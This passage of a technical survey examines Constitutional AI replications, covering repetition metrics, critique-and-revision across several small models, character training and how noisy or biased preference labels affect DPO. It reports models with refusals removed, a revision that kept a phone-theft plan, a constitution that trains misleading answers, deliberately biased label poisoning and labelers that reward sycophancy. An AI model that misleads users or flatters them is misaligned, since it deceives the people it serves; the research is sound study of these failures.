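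Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the invented answer "Lock your router with a password. Have a great day! Have a great day! Have a great day!" has 18 words and therefore 17 two-word sequences. Ten are unique, so rep-2 is 1 − 10/17, or 0.41, and distinct-2 is 0.59. The last sentence repeats an earlier one, so the answer counts as a tail loop. The table also includes a version with a single closing and one that ends in six identical emojis.

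| Invented answer | Total pairs | Unique pairs | rep-2 | distinct-2 | Tail loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closing sentence | 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Closing sentence three times | 17 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Six emojis and no closing | 11 | 7 | 0.36 | 0.64 | Yes |

The tail-loop rate over these three answers is two in three. The result in the emoji row depends on how the script splits text. This script counts each emoji as a word, but one that splits only at spaces would count the six emojis as a single word, and one that strips symbols would delete them. Either of those scripts would give the answer a perfect score and miss the pattern that Zhang found.

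The cutoff depends on the kind of text. The instruction set that gave Li and colleagues their least repetitive model had a rep-2 of about 0.055, so a batch of revisions far above that is worth checking. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) used eight-token sequences to sort a model's own answers. It kept answers with a repetition rate of at most 0.03 and marked those at 0.10 or more as bad, along with any that had two or more repeated sentences or reached the length limit. Pipis and colleagues count a loop only when some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. That threshold suits long mathematical reasoning but would not flag any of the three answers in the table.

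It makes sense to run the measures on the revisions before SFT, on both answers in each pair before DPO, and on fresh output after each stage. The output test should include a low sampling temperature, which makes a model stick to its most probable words, because Pipis and colleagues found far more looping at low temperatures.

### Size as an explanation

Zhang's argument for size rests on a comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which did not have this problem. But Anthropic also used a generator trained on human ratings and plenty of ordinary helpful data, and the model still picked up stock reassurances after too much reinforcement learning.

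Mistral 7B is a closer match in size. Hugging Face gave its generator worked examples, reported no such loop, and saw no drop in MT-Bench. The share of revisions in the training data may matter more than the worked examples. Revisions made up at most a tenth of Hugging Face's SFT data, while Zhang's student seems to have trained on revisions alone. A flaw in so small a share of the data is much easier to outweigh. Hugging Face also never counted loops, so it could have missed a low rate.

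Larger models also put emojis in synthetic data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta used simple rules to remove excessive emojis and exclamation points from the early training data for its own assistants.

Larger models tend to loop less, but the change is gradual. Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's older OPT models fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a lot. Pipis and colleagues tested one family of reasoning models at low temperature and found loops in 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. In *One Byte, One Token*, 46% of a 27-billion-parameter model's answers contained a repeated eight-token sequence, although converting the model to read single bytes may have contributed. These results don't suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model must loop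 or that a much larger one won't.

The broader claim, that self-improvement only emerges with size, has had better tests on problems with checkable answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had base models answer math questions, grade their own answers and keep the best ones. They then measured the gain in accuracy from this selection:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{selected}}) - J(f)$$

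$J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$'s ordinary answers, and $J(f_{\text{selected}})$ is the accuracy of those it kept. If the gap is zero or negative, the model has nothing to gain from training on its own selection. Llama 2 7B's gap was zero or negative under nearly every grading method. Llama 3 8B had a positive gap when it reasoned in writing before grading, but sometimes not when it only chose between "correct" and "incorrect". The two models are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Song and colleagues found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, rises steadily with pretraining compute, and Llama 3 was trained with far more compute than Llama 2.

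Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on their own verdicts about logic puzzles. Accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% for Gemma 3 1B, but from 31.0% to 40.7% for Gemma 3 4B, which is half the size of Zhang's model. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% for its verdicts to be worth training on. That figure is a guess because they trained only three sizes, but it concerns skill at the task more than model size.

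Llama 3 405B is also a counterexample among the largest models. Meta found that training it on its own code did not help, and could even make it worse, until the pipeline ran the code and fed back the errors. But math, puzzles and code have right answers, and a model that judges them well could still be bad at rewriting a harmful reply.

A test of Zhang's explanation would have to separate two claims, that a small generator writes noisier revisions and that a small student is worse at ignoring the noise. Researchers could have Llama 3 8B and 70B each write revisions for the same prompts, with the same principles and sampling settings, and then train each size on each set separately. If the 70B student also looped on the 8B revisions, a larger student would not be enough to prevent looping. If the 8B student stopped looping on the 70B revisions, the data would be the main problem. All four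 runs would need the same share of helpful conversations, a measured loop rate and more than one random seed. Calling the ability emergent would require testing at least a third model size, because two sizes can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement.

### Cleaning with GPT-4o-mini

In the follow-up, Zhang acted on the data explanation by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, clean about 22,000 responses. It was told to cut repeated sentences and sign-offs down to one, remove emojis and stray foreign characters, delete unfinished final sentences, and fix the punctuation. It was not to add anything or make a response more or less compliant, so refusals had to stay equally strong. Zhang does not report checking how often GPT-4o-mini followed these instructions, though comparing a hundred responses before and after cleaning would be an easy way to do so.

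GPT-4o-mini cleaned the revisions before SFT, and later cleaned both of the student's answers in each pair before GPT-4o compared them. The student may still repeat itself after training on clean revisions, and the second cleaning keeps DPO from training on those loops. The drawback is that the student no longer gets any pairs in which a looping answer loses to a clean one.

Training ran smoothly, and preference accuracy rose from 0.316 to 0.676 over one pass of DPO. This metric is the share of pairs in which the model has shifted toward the preferred answer since training began. The low initial value is probably an artifact. Before the first update the model hasn't changed, so every pair is a tie, and the usual code counts ties as misses. The final value is ordinary, since Hugging Face lists 0.6725 on held-out pairs for its Mistral model.

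These curves can't show that the model no longer collapses, although Zhang reads them as evidence that it doesn't. During DPO, the log records the probability the model assigns to existing answers. Loops develop when the model continues its own text, which it doesn't do in this kind of training. Zhang notes that the new curves resemble the "healthy portion" of those from the original run, which ended in a looping model. The follow-up also used nearly twice as many preference pairs (9,844 against about 5,000) and did not rerun the uncleaned version for comparison. It shows that the pipeline trains without trouble on cleaned data. Zhang prepared tests of whether the assistant loops less, stays as safe or regains its helpfulness, but had not run them.

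Running the models now may take some work, because Zhang's page on Hugging Face lists the cleaned SFT model at 8 billion parameters but the final DPO model at only 266,000. Llama 3 8B has 65 normalization layers of 4,096 weights each, for a total of 266,240, so the DPO upload probably contains little besides those weights. The cleaned preference pairs are public, so someone could repeat the DPO stage from the SFT model.

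The cleaning, if it works, adds more outside supervision. GPT-4 had already written the answers that taught Llama to converse, and GPT-4o had labeled the pairs. Now GPT-4o-mini also produces the final text of every revision. A short script could remove emojis and repeated sentences without this supervision, as Meta's rules did. Zhang had planned to compare no cleaning with cleaning by rules, by a model, and by both, but ran only the version with a model.

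DPO can also use the loops directly, as rejected answers. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that about 7,000 such pairs reduced repetition in a 7-billion-parameter model and that the same data also helped a 29-billion-parameter model. Overdoing this can harm a model's abilities, so the loop rate needs to be checked alongside a test of ability. In *One Byte, One Token*, the first attempt cut the share of bad answers from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning on clean answers before DPO brought accuracy back up to 92.7%. A later round cut the share of bad answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered.

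### Fluent revisions that are still harmful

None of these repairs would catch the fault in the Mistral 7B course project, where a revision based on a critique about gender bias kept a plan for stealing a phone. The revision was fluent, had no loops and satisfied the principle it was written for. It was harmful only as an answer to its prompt, so the repetition measures would not flag it. GPT-4o-mini, instructed not to change how far an answer complies with the request, would correct the punctuation and leave the plan in.

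Finding such revisions means judging the prompt and the revision together, which proved hard to automate in the same project. When its author asked Claude models to flag harmful answers, a small one failed as the answers got more elaborate. A stronger one missed some that opened with a warning and then gave the dangerous information. Stricter instructions caught more of these but also flagged more harmless answers, and the author went back to reading the answers by hand. Revisions are especially likely to put a warning before dangerous information, because the generator has just been told to sound more responsible. It may help to delete the warnings first and have the judge look only at the remaining text.

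## Running the same principles through several models

Each replication so far used a single generator, so none shows how the same instructions would work on another model. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, gave the same critique and revision prompts to four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B from Google and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. The fourth was R1-Llama, which DeepSeek made by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on answers from its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

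### Four models critique their own answers

Chacón Menke and Phan first removed the models' tendency to refuse, so that they would produce harmful answers to critique. Each model then answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories. In the critique step, the researchers prompted the model to assess whether its answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and to recommend a refusal if necessary. In the revision step, they prompted it to rewrite the answer in light of the critique, and to refuse politely if the request itself was harmful.

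The two Llama-based models improved most, and R1-Llama's revisions had no harmful content in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved much less. They mostly failed at the critique, where they often missed the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem, but its revision kept the harmful content and added warnings. R1-Llama made both kinds of mistake, but less often.

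The revision prompt repeated the rule about harmful questions, so Gemma and Qwen could still have refused after a poor critique. Their results suggest that repeating the rule had little effect. Perhaps a critique that finds nothing wrong outweighs a general reminder that follows it.

Chacón Menke and Phan attribute R1-Llama's lead over Llama 3.1 to the written reasoning it produces before answering. The two models share a base model, so the difference must come from their later training. But Meta and DeepSeek used entirely different data for that training, and written reasoning is only one of the differences between the resulting models.

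### Recognizing harm and criticizing it

Removing refusals damaged the four models unequally, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The table shows accuracy (%) on two tests before and after the removal. In the morality test, a model judges whether an everyday action is wrong, and guessing scores about 50%. The other test uses the questions on illegal activities from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test.

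| Model | Morality, before | Morality, after | Illegal activities, before | Illegal activities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 56.8 | 56.2 | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7 | 71.8 | 88.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.7 | 53.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 |

Qwen's morality score fell 20 points, to near chance. Chacón Menke and Phan read its answers and found that it now almost always replied "no" when asked whether something was wrong. A model that does this will write useless critiques. Yet the same model still scored 82% on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions. It could identify harm from a list of choices, but often didn't report it when asked an open question about its own answer.

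The damage is a weaker explanation for Gemma's failure. Gemma lost only two points on morality and still scored higher than either Llama-based model. It lost more on some safety topics, including seven points on illegal activities, where it still scored only slightly below Llama 3.1. R1-Llama, which wrote the best revisions, had the lowest score of the four on illegal activities. In this small group, a model's score on questions about harm poorly predicted how well it would critique a harmful answer.

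The prompts also differed slightly. Before each critique, the other three models received a system prompt describing them as ethical evaluators. Gemma 2 does not support system prompts, and adding the text to the user's message made its answers more harmful, so Chacón Menke and Phan left it out.

A fairer comparison would keep the models' refusals in place and have all four critique the same harmful answers, written in advance by another model. This would separate skill at critique from the damage done by removing refusals and from differences in the first answers. The experiment shows that one set of instructions can fail at different steps in different models, but a fairer comparison could rank the four differently.

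Chacón Menke and Phan did not train any model on the revisions. The Llama 3 8B run trained a student but had no second model for comparison. Fine-tuning could reduce or amplify the differences between generators.

### Leaving out the critique

If a model critiques badly, asking for the revision directly may work better. Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, compared the two approaches in eight languages with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a larger relative of Mistral 7B. The generator was the chat version with its refusals removed, and the student was the base version. The harmful requests came from a dataset that labels each one with its type of harm. Bevan inserted that label into Anthropic's principles, so a request about violence got a principle about violence. This avoids the earlier mismatch in which a plan to steal a phone was checked for misogyny.

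GPT-4o judged the models' answers to 600 held-out requests. It rated 25% of answers as harmful for the student trained on critiqued revisions and 14% for the student trained on direct revisions. The rate was 25% for Mistral AI's own chat version and 31% for a baseline fine-tuned only on general data. The baseline had no DPO stage, so the fairest comparison is between the two constitutional students.

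Bai and colleagues had found the opposite for small models, whose revisions scored better after a critique. Bevan suspects that data quality explains the difference. The critiqued revisions opened with stray remarks much more often, even after worked examples and filtering, a problem Hugging Face had also seen. The generator also still refused many requests and answered only 45% of the test requests harmfully, so many preference pairs probably had little harm to correct. Bevan had not yet tested helpfulness, so the 14% could include needless refusals.

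Only one model generated the data, so the project can't show whether the advantage of direct revision depends on the generator. Chacón Menke and Phan's results suggest it might. Leaving out the critiques could help with Gemma and Qwen, whose critiques sometimes made matters worse, but with Llama 3.1 it would remove a useful step, since that model's critiques were often right.

### Character constitutions on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

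In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on the same constitutions. The researchers wrote eleven constitutions, each for a different character, including a humorous assistant, a loving one and a deliberately misaligned one. Each constitution consists of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

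GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger open model, was given the constitution in its prompt and wrote the preferred answers for DPO. Each student answered the same prompts without the constitution, and those answers became the rejected ones. After DPO, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself for a round of fine-tuning.

To measure character, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing which. GLM 4.5 Air then read the answer and judged which trait the model had chosen. About 25,000 such choices gave a ranking of roughly 150 traits for each model. The average rank correlation between the three models, where 1 would mean identical rankings, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

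The three students had become much more alike, which could mean that the constitution outweighed the differences between the models. But all three had also learned from preferred answers written by the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, whose style might have made them converge. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. Repeating the training with a different teacher for each student could separate the two explanations.

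The models still differed in how well they kept the trained character. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. After DPO alone, a classifier identified the trained character from the continuation with a score of 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect. Further training on the students' own texts raised these scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Qwen gained the most but still slipped back into its old character more often than the other two.

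The misaligned constitution had more uneven effects, which varied by both model and test. It tells the assistant to give plausible information that may mislead, so a model that follows it should answer factual questions less accurately. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, all three models fell from about 59%, Llama to 42%, Gemma to 49% and Qwen to 53%. Qwen fell the least on that test but the most on TruthfulQA, where its score dropped from 55% to 36%.

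*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied the same training method to Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model, using characters who hold an earlier era's false beliefs. When challenged, Llama defended those beliefs 62% of the time and Qwen 42%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the results barely distinguish the two models.

### Each model as its own teacher

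Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, removed the shared teacher. They used two Qwen models and two Gemma models, and a copy of each student served as its own teacher. The student answers an ordinary question about a risky decision. The frozen copy, which has the constitution in its prompt, then calculates how probable it finds each token of that answer. Training minimizes the gap between the two:

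$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|c,x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $\pi_0$ the frozen copy and $c$ the constitution. The constitution appears only in the last term, so the student can learn only its own starting model's interpretation of the text.

The constitutions describe an agent that is moderately cautious with its own money. It takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions that differ in style and detail, and trained every model on all twelve. The table shows how often each model, trained on the version that worked best for it, chose the option such an agent would prefer in a multiple-choice test of gambles.

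| Model | Untrained | Constitution in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With the constitution in the prompt, the four models followed it almost equally well. After training, the Gemma models did as well without the constitution in the prompt as with it, while the Qwen models gained far less. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smaller Gemma beat the larger Qwen by a wide margin. Testing a model with the principles in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict what a student model will learn from them.

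Qwen does not necessarily learn character badly. Training updated small added matrices, as in Dromedary, and because of differences in architecture these reached only some of Qwen's attention layers. The result also depends on the test. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students averaged 0.90 and 0.95, higher than the same models scored with the constitution in the prompt. The students had evidently learned something that the original menu of gambles did not reveal.

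A short pilot run would also have ranked the models wrongly. Qwen improved early and then leveled off. Gemma changed little over roughly the first two million tokens of training answers and then improved sharply.

The wording of the constitution mattered more for some models than for others. Two versions differ only in style. One uses statements such as "I am risk-averse", and the other replaces them with procedures, such as one to follow "whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Averaged over three levels of stakes, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.83 with the statements and 0.56 with the procedures, while Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.33 and 0.30. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that style hardly matters.

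Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on a constitution unrelated to risk, about the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. This raised Gemma 4 12B's score from 0.10 to 0.22. Part of a model's apparent response to a set of principles can come from the training itself, and training on an unrelated constitution is an easy way to measure how much.

Models also differ in how well they follow rules that their fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a charter of seven rules for choosing trading ships, so no model could have known it already. They trained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma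 3 4B's behavior did not change no matter how many documents it was trained on. GLM-4.5-Air is about four times the size of Gemma 3 27B, so comparing those two does not separate the effect of size from that of model family.

### One rule, several readings

Two models can follow a rule equally faithfully and still behave differently because they interpret it differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to the problem judges face with vague laws. Under a rule such as "minimize harm", one critique might cover only physical injury, while another might include hurt feelings or a damaged reputation. Courts have precedents and appeals to settle this, but Constitutional AI has nothing similar, so the critiquing model's interpretation goes straight into the training data.

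Even the strongest models of 2025 differed in this way. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three of them whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. Any two of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers.

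In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. If these models were generating training data, Claude would have rewritten the curriculum and o3 would have left it alone, so models trained on their outputs would have learned different behavior from the same rule. These were deliberately hard cases, however, and the models would presumably agree more often on ordinary requests.

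Some of the disagreement between models is inconsistency within each model. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), six models applied identical principles to pairs of answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they disagreed 28% of the time about which answer it favored. But a single model asked twice disagreed with itself about 20% of the time. Comparisons of generators should therefore run each one more than once, to separate random variation from differences in interpretation.

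More detailed rules help if the model can use them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with long documents full of rulings on borderline cases. With the short definitions, models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations in every 1,000. With the long documents, disagreement among the strongest models fell below 3 in 1,000. Most of the conversations were harmless, so these rates are far lower than those from hard cases. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed about ten times as often as the strongest models. A 20-billion-parameter open model designed to read such policies mostly matched the strongest ones, so training for the task may matter more than size.

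Improving a principle's wording for one model may not help another. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies and recorded which verdicts changed. The cases that changed hardly overlapped between models. A principle also has little effect on a model that already follows it. When *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four medical constitutions, the models' scores for acting in the patient's interest started near the maximum and barely moved. Scores for respecting the patient's autonomy and for justice started lower and changed more.

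### Checks before generating data

A trial on a few hundred answers can show where a new generator is likely to fail. Another model or a person should write the answers, and all the candidate models should critique the same ones. The candidates then don't have to produce harmful answers, so nobody needs to remove their refusals and risk damaging them, as happened with Qwen.

To measure how well a model detects violations, one can run the pipeline's exact critique prompt on about 100 answers that each contain a known violation, then count the critiques that name it. A complaint about something else counts as a miss. Multiple-choice questions can't replace this test, because Qwen did well on them and still missed the harm in its own answers. With 100 answers, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a small gap between two models could be due to chance.

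To measure how well a model revises, researchers can give it the same harmful answers with correct, handwritten critiques, so that weak critiques don't hide its ability to revise. They can then check whether the revised answer, apart from any warnings, would still help someone do harm. The test is worth repeating without critiques, since direct revision worked better for Mistral-Nemo.

A test for false alarms can use about 100 harmless answers, including some to questions that only sound dangerous, such as the one about famous bank robbers. The two measures are how often the critique flags a problem and how often the revision loses useful information. Chacón Menke and Phan found by trial and error that their models stopped rewriting harmless answers once the critique prompt listed the kinds of harm and recommended refusing only "if necessary". They give no figures, and another model may need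 different wording.

The first two checks give a rough estimate of how much harmful text will end up in the training data. Let $h$ be the share of first answers that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the critique catches, $r$ the share of caught answers that the revision repairs, and $s$ the share of missed answers that it repairs anyway. The share of revisions that are still harmful is then

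$$h\,[1 - d\,r - (1-d)\,s]$$

The figures in the table are invented. They assume that 80% of first answers are harmful and that the revision repairs 10% of the harmful answers the critique missed. They describe one model whose critiques often miss the harm, as Gemma's did, and one whose critiques identify it but whose revisions often leave it in, as Llama 3.1's did.

| Invented model | Caught ($d$) | Repaired once caught ($r$) | Revisions still harmful |
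|---|---|---|---|
| Weak critic | 0.6 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Weak critic, better critique prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Weak reviser | 0.9 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Weak reviser, perfect critiques | 1.0 | 0.5 | 40% |

Better critiques cut the weak critic's harmful share by more than half but hardly help the weak reviser, which needs a revision prompt that forbids keeping harmful content and just adding a warning. If the critique wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers and the revision turns each into a refusal, another 6% of the training data will teach the student to refuse for no reason.

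## Choosing the model that labels preferences

A model that labels preferences poorly is harder to notice than one that writes revisions poorly, because the student isn't trained on any text the labeler writes. Anyone who reads the revisions can spot a theft plan or a row of emojis, but a wrongly labeled pair differs from a correctly labeled one only in which answer is marked as preferred.

Writing answers and labeling preferences call for different abilities. The model that writes has to produce one acceptable answer, and it can fall back on a stock refusal. The model that labels has to distinguish between two answers that are often about equally good or equally bad. A team can use a different model for each task, as Zhang did when GPT-4o labeled pairs that Llama 3 8B had written.

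### The same student with a larger labeler

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) came closest to changing only the labeler, which was either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. The student was always the base LLaMA-7B, and the reward model always started from LLaMA-7B too. The labeler judged pairs of answers to Anthropic's harmful prompts using the 16 harmlessness instructions from Constitutional AI.

In one conversation, a user wants to call somebody an offensive name. One of LLaMA-7B's answers suggests a tweet, and the other suggests a more general claim. Neither answer refuses, yet LLaMA-7B as labeler gave the second a 0.58 probability of being better. The preference was even weaker in roughly 60% of its pairs. LLaMA-30B's labels showed much stronger preferences.

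Yang and colleagues then checked how often the resulting reward models agreed with human choices on 2,000 of Anthropic's pairs. The last two rows of the table use a different labeling method, described below.

| Source of the labels | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B as judge | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| LLaMA-30B as judge | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, contrasting prompts | 52.4 | 64.4 |
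| LLaMA-30B, contrasting prompts | 55.9 | 66.7 |

On harmlessness, both judges produced reward models that did worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Several instructions also ask for helpfulness, which can favor the answer that complies. A small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may also choose the harmful one just because the question contains the word "harmful".

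Adding worked examples to the labeling prompt raised the harmlessness figures to 40.6% for LLaMA-7B and 57.0% for LLaMA-30B, so only the larger model got above chance. But the student trained on those better labels responded to almost everything by offering to ask some questions, even when a user had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples, which were all about harm, outweighed the instructions to be helpful. The student trained on LLaMA-30B's labels without examples was reasonably harmless in practice despite the 45.7% figure. Agreement with human labels can therefore help flag problems, but it only loosely predicts how the finished assistant will behave.

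### Pairs that need no judge

*RLCD* avoids the judging step with a method called reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. The generator answers each prompt twice. The pipeline inserts a short description such as "harmless response" just before the first answer and "harmful response" just before the second, and the first automatically counts as preferred. For the name-calling request, the first answer warned that the claim was probably false and could do serious damage, while the second told the user to go ahead. Yang and colleagues kept the two descriptions as alike as possible so that the answers would differ in harm and not in style.

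Human annotators compared the finished student models on 200 prompts per matchup. The two sides' scores in each matchup are scaled to add up to 9. The table shows how contrasting prompts scored against AI labeling.

| Model supplying the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 |

With the larger model, AI labeling almost caught up. This is not due to the labeler alone, because LLaMA-30B also wrote the answers in its runs. In a second experiment that isolates the labels better, Yang and colleagues kept the pairs from the contrasting prompts unchanged and had the model that wrote them judge them in the usual way. They trained one student on the automatic labels and another on the judged ones, and GPT-4 compared the two for harmlessness. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on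 automatic labels 86% of the time. With LLaMA-30B, it preferred that student only 55% of the time, and on a separate story-outlining task it preferred the student trained on judged labels 64% of the time. LLaMA-7B was evidently far better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards.

This is a simple fix for someone stuck with a small model. As in Hugging Face's recipe, though, nobody checks whether the answer assumed to be better actually is. The result depends on how well the generator responds to the two descriptions, and the 7B version's reward model still agreed with people on harmlessness only 52.4% of the time. Accidental differences between the descriptions also affect training. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness after noticing that the student would otherwise learn to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

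A simpler alternative is to fine-tune LLaMA-7B on the good answers alone, which is close to what Dromedary did. Human annotators rated the resulting student almost the same as the full method's on harmlessness (4.49 versus 4.51), but much lower on helpfulness prompts (3.27 versus 5.73).

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose each label is right with probability $q$, and the errors are independent of each other and of what the answers contain. Count a label for the truly better answer as +1 and a label for the worse one as −1. The average is then

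$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

If a labeler picks the correct response with probability $q$, the share of the preference signal that survives labeling is $2q-1$, which ranges from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a perfect labeler. Random variation in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many pairs for the same precision. The number of pairs needed therefore grows as $1/(2q-1)^2$.

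SALMON gives two realistic values of $q$. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, its fine-tuned labeler matched people's choices 54.3% of the time, and its reward model matched them 70.3% of the time after pre-training on existing preferences.

| Accuracy ($q$) | Signal ($2q-1$) | Pairs needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.543 | 0.086 | 135 |
| 0.703 | 0.406 | 6 |
| 0.900 | 0.800 | 1.6 |

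A source that labels with 54.3% accuracy needs roughly $(0.406/0.086)^2 \approx 22$ times as many pairs as one with 70.3% accuracy. At 54.3%, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 74 perfect ones, compared with about 1,650 at 70.3%. The 16-point gap matters this much because the lower accuracy is close to 50%, where labels carry no information. Below 50%, labels are wrong more often than right, so extra pairs only push the student further toward the wrong answer.

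People's labels also contain mistakes, so agreement with them isn't the same as accuracy. If people are right with probability $h$, and their errors are independent of the model's, then the measured signal is the true signal multiplied by $2h-1$. This factor is the same for both sources, so it cancels in the ratio of their signals and the figure of 22 doesn't change.

The same arithmetic appears in formal work on DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied preference labels that flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, which is $1-q$ here. They proved that the trained model's shortfall from the ideal is at most of the order of

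$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Since $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $2q-1$, holding this bound steady requires the same squared increase in pairs. The proof assumes a simplified kind of model and a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate.

Ordinary DPO makes no such correction. According to a theorem in *ROPO* (2024), randomly flipped labels pull each preference DPO learns toward one half. If the better answer should win 90% of the time, a model trained ideally on labels with 70.3% accuracy favors it 66% of the time. With 54.3% accuracy, the model favors it 53% of the time. The model still prefers the better answer, but collecting more pairs doesn't restore the lost margin.

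### Errors that all point the same way

The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and a labeler's errors usually aren't. Random mistakes partly cancel, but training picks up mistakes that follow a visible feature of the answer. For example, SALMON's labeler chose correctly only about 20% of the time when one answer praised itself. On those pairs the signal is $2 \times 0.2 - 1$, or −0.6, which rewards self-praise fairly strongly.

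Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, deliberately created such a pattern. Their data consisted of recommendations between two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Whenever a label went against the gender stereotype, they reversed it with a chosen probability. They fine-tuned ordinary reward models on the altered labels, used those models to select training answers, and trained student models on the selected answers.

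The highest bias setting reversed between 42% and 48% of all the labels. Random reversals at that rate would have left almost no signal, but these reversals taught the student models to follow the stereotype. The models did so more often as the researchers added more bias. They also followed the stereotype when recommending movies, which the altered labels had not covered.

Gaebler and colleagues also found differences between labelers given the same rules. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each ranked answers with Claude's full constitution in the prompt. The models also scored every answer on a rubric of 89 behaviors drawn from the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight for each behavior so that the weighted scores reproduced the rankings as closely as possible. A positive weight means the labeler tended to rank answers higher when they showed the behavior.

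The weight on sycophancy, meaning a judgment that shifts toward what the user wants to hear, was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's labels therefore rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. Each model ranked its own set of candidate answers and did its own scoring, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who used Gemma's rankings unchanged would have trained the student to be sycophantic while believing that the constitution was reducing sycophancy.

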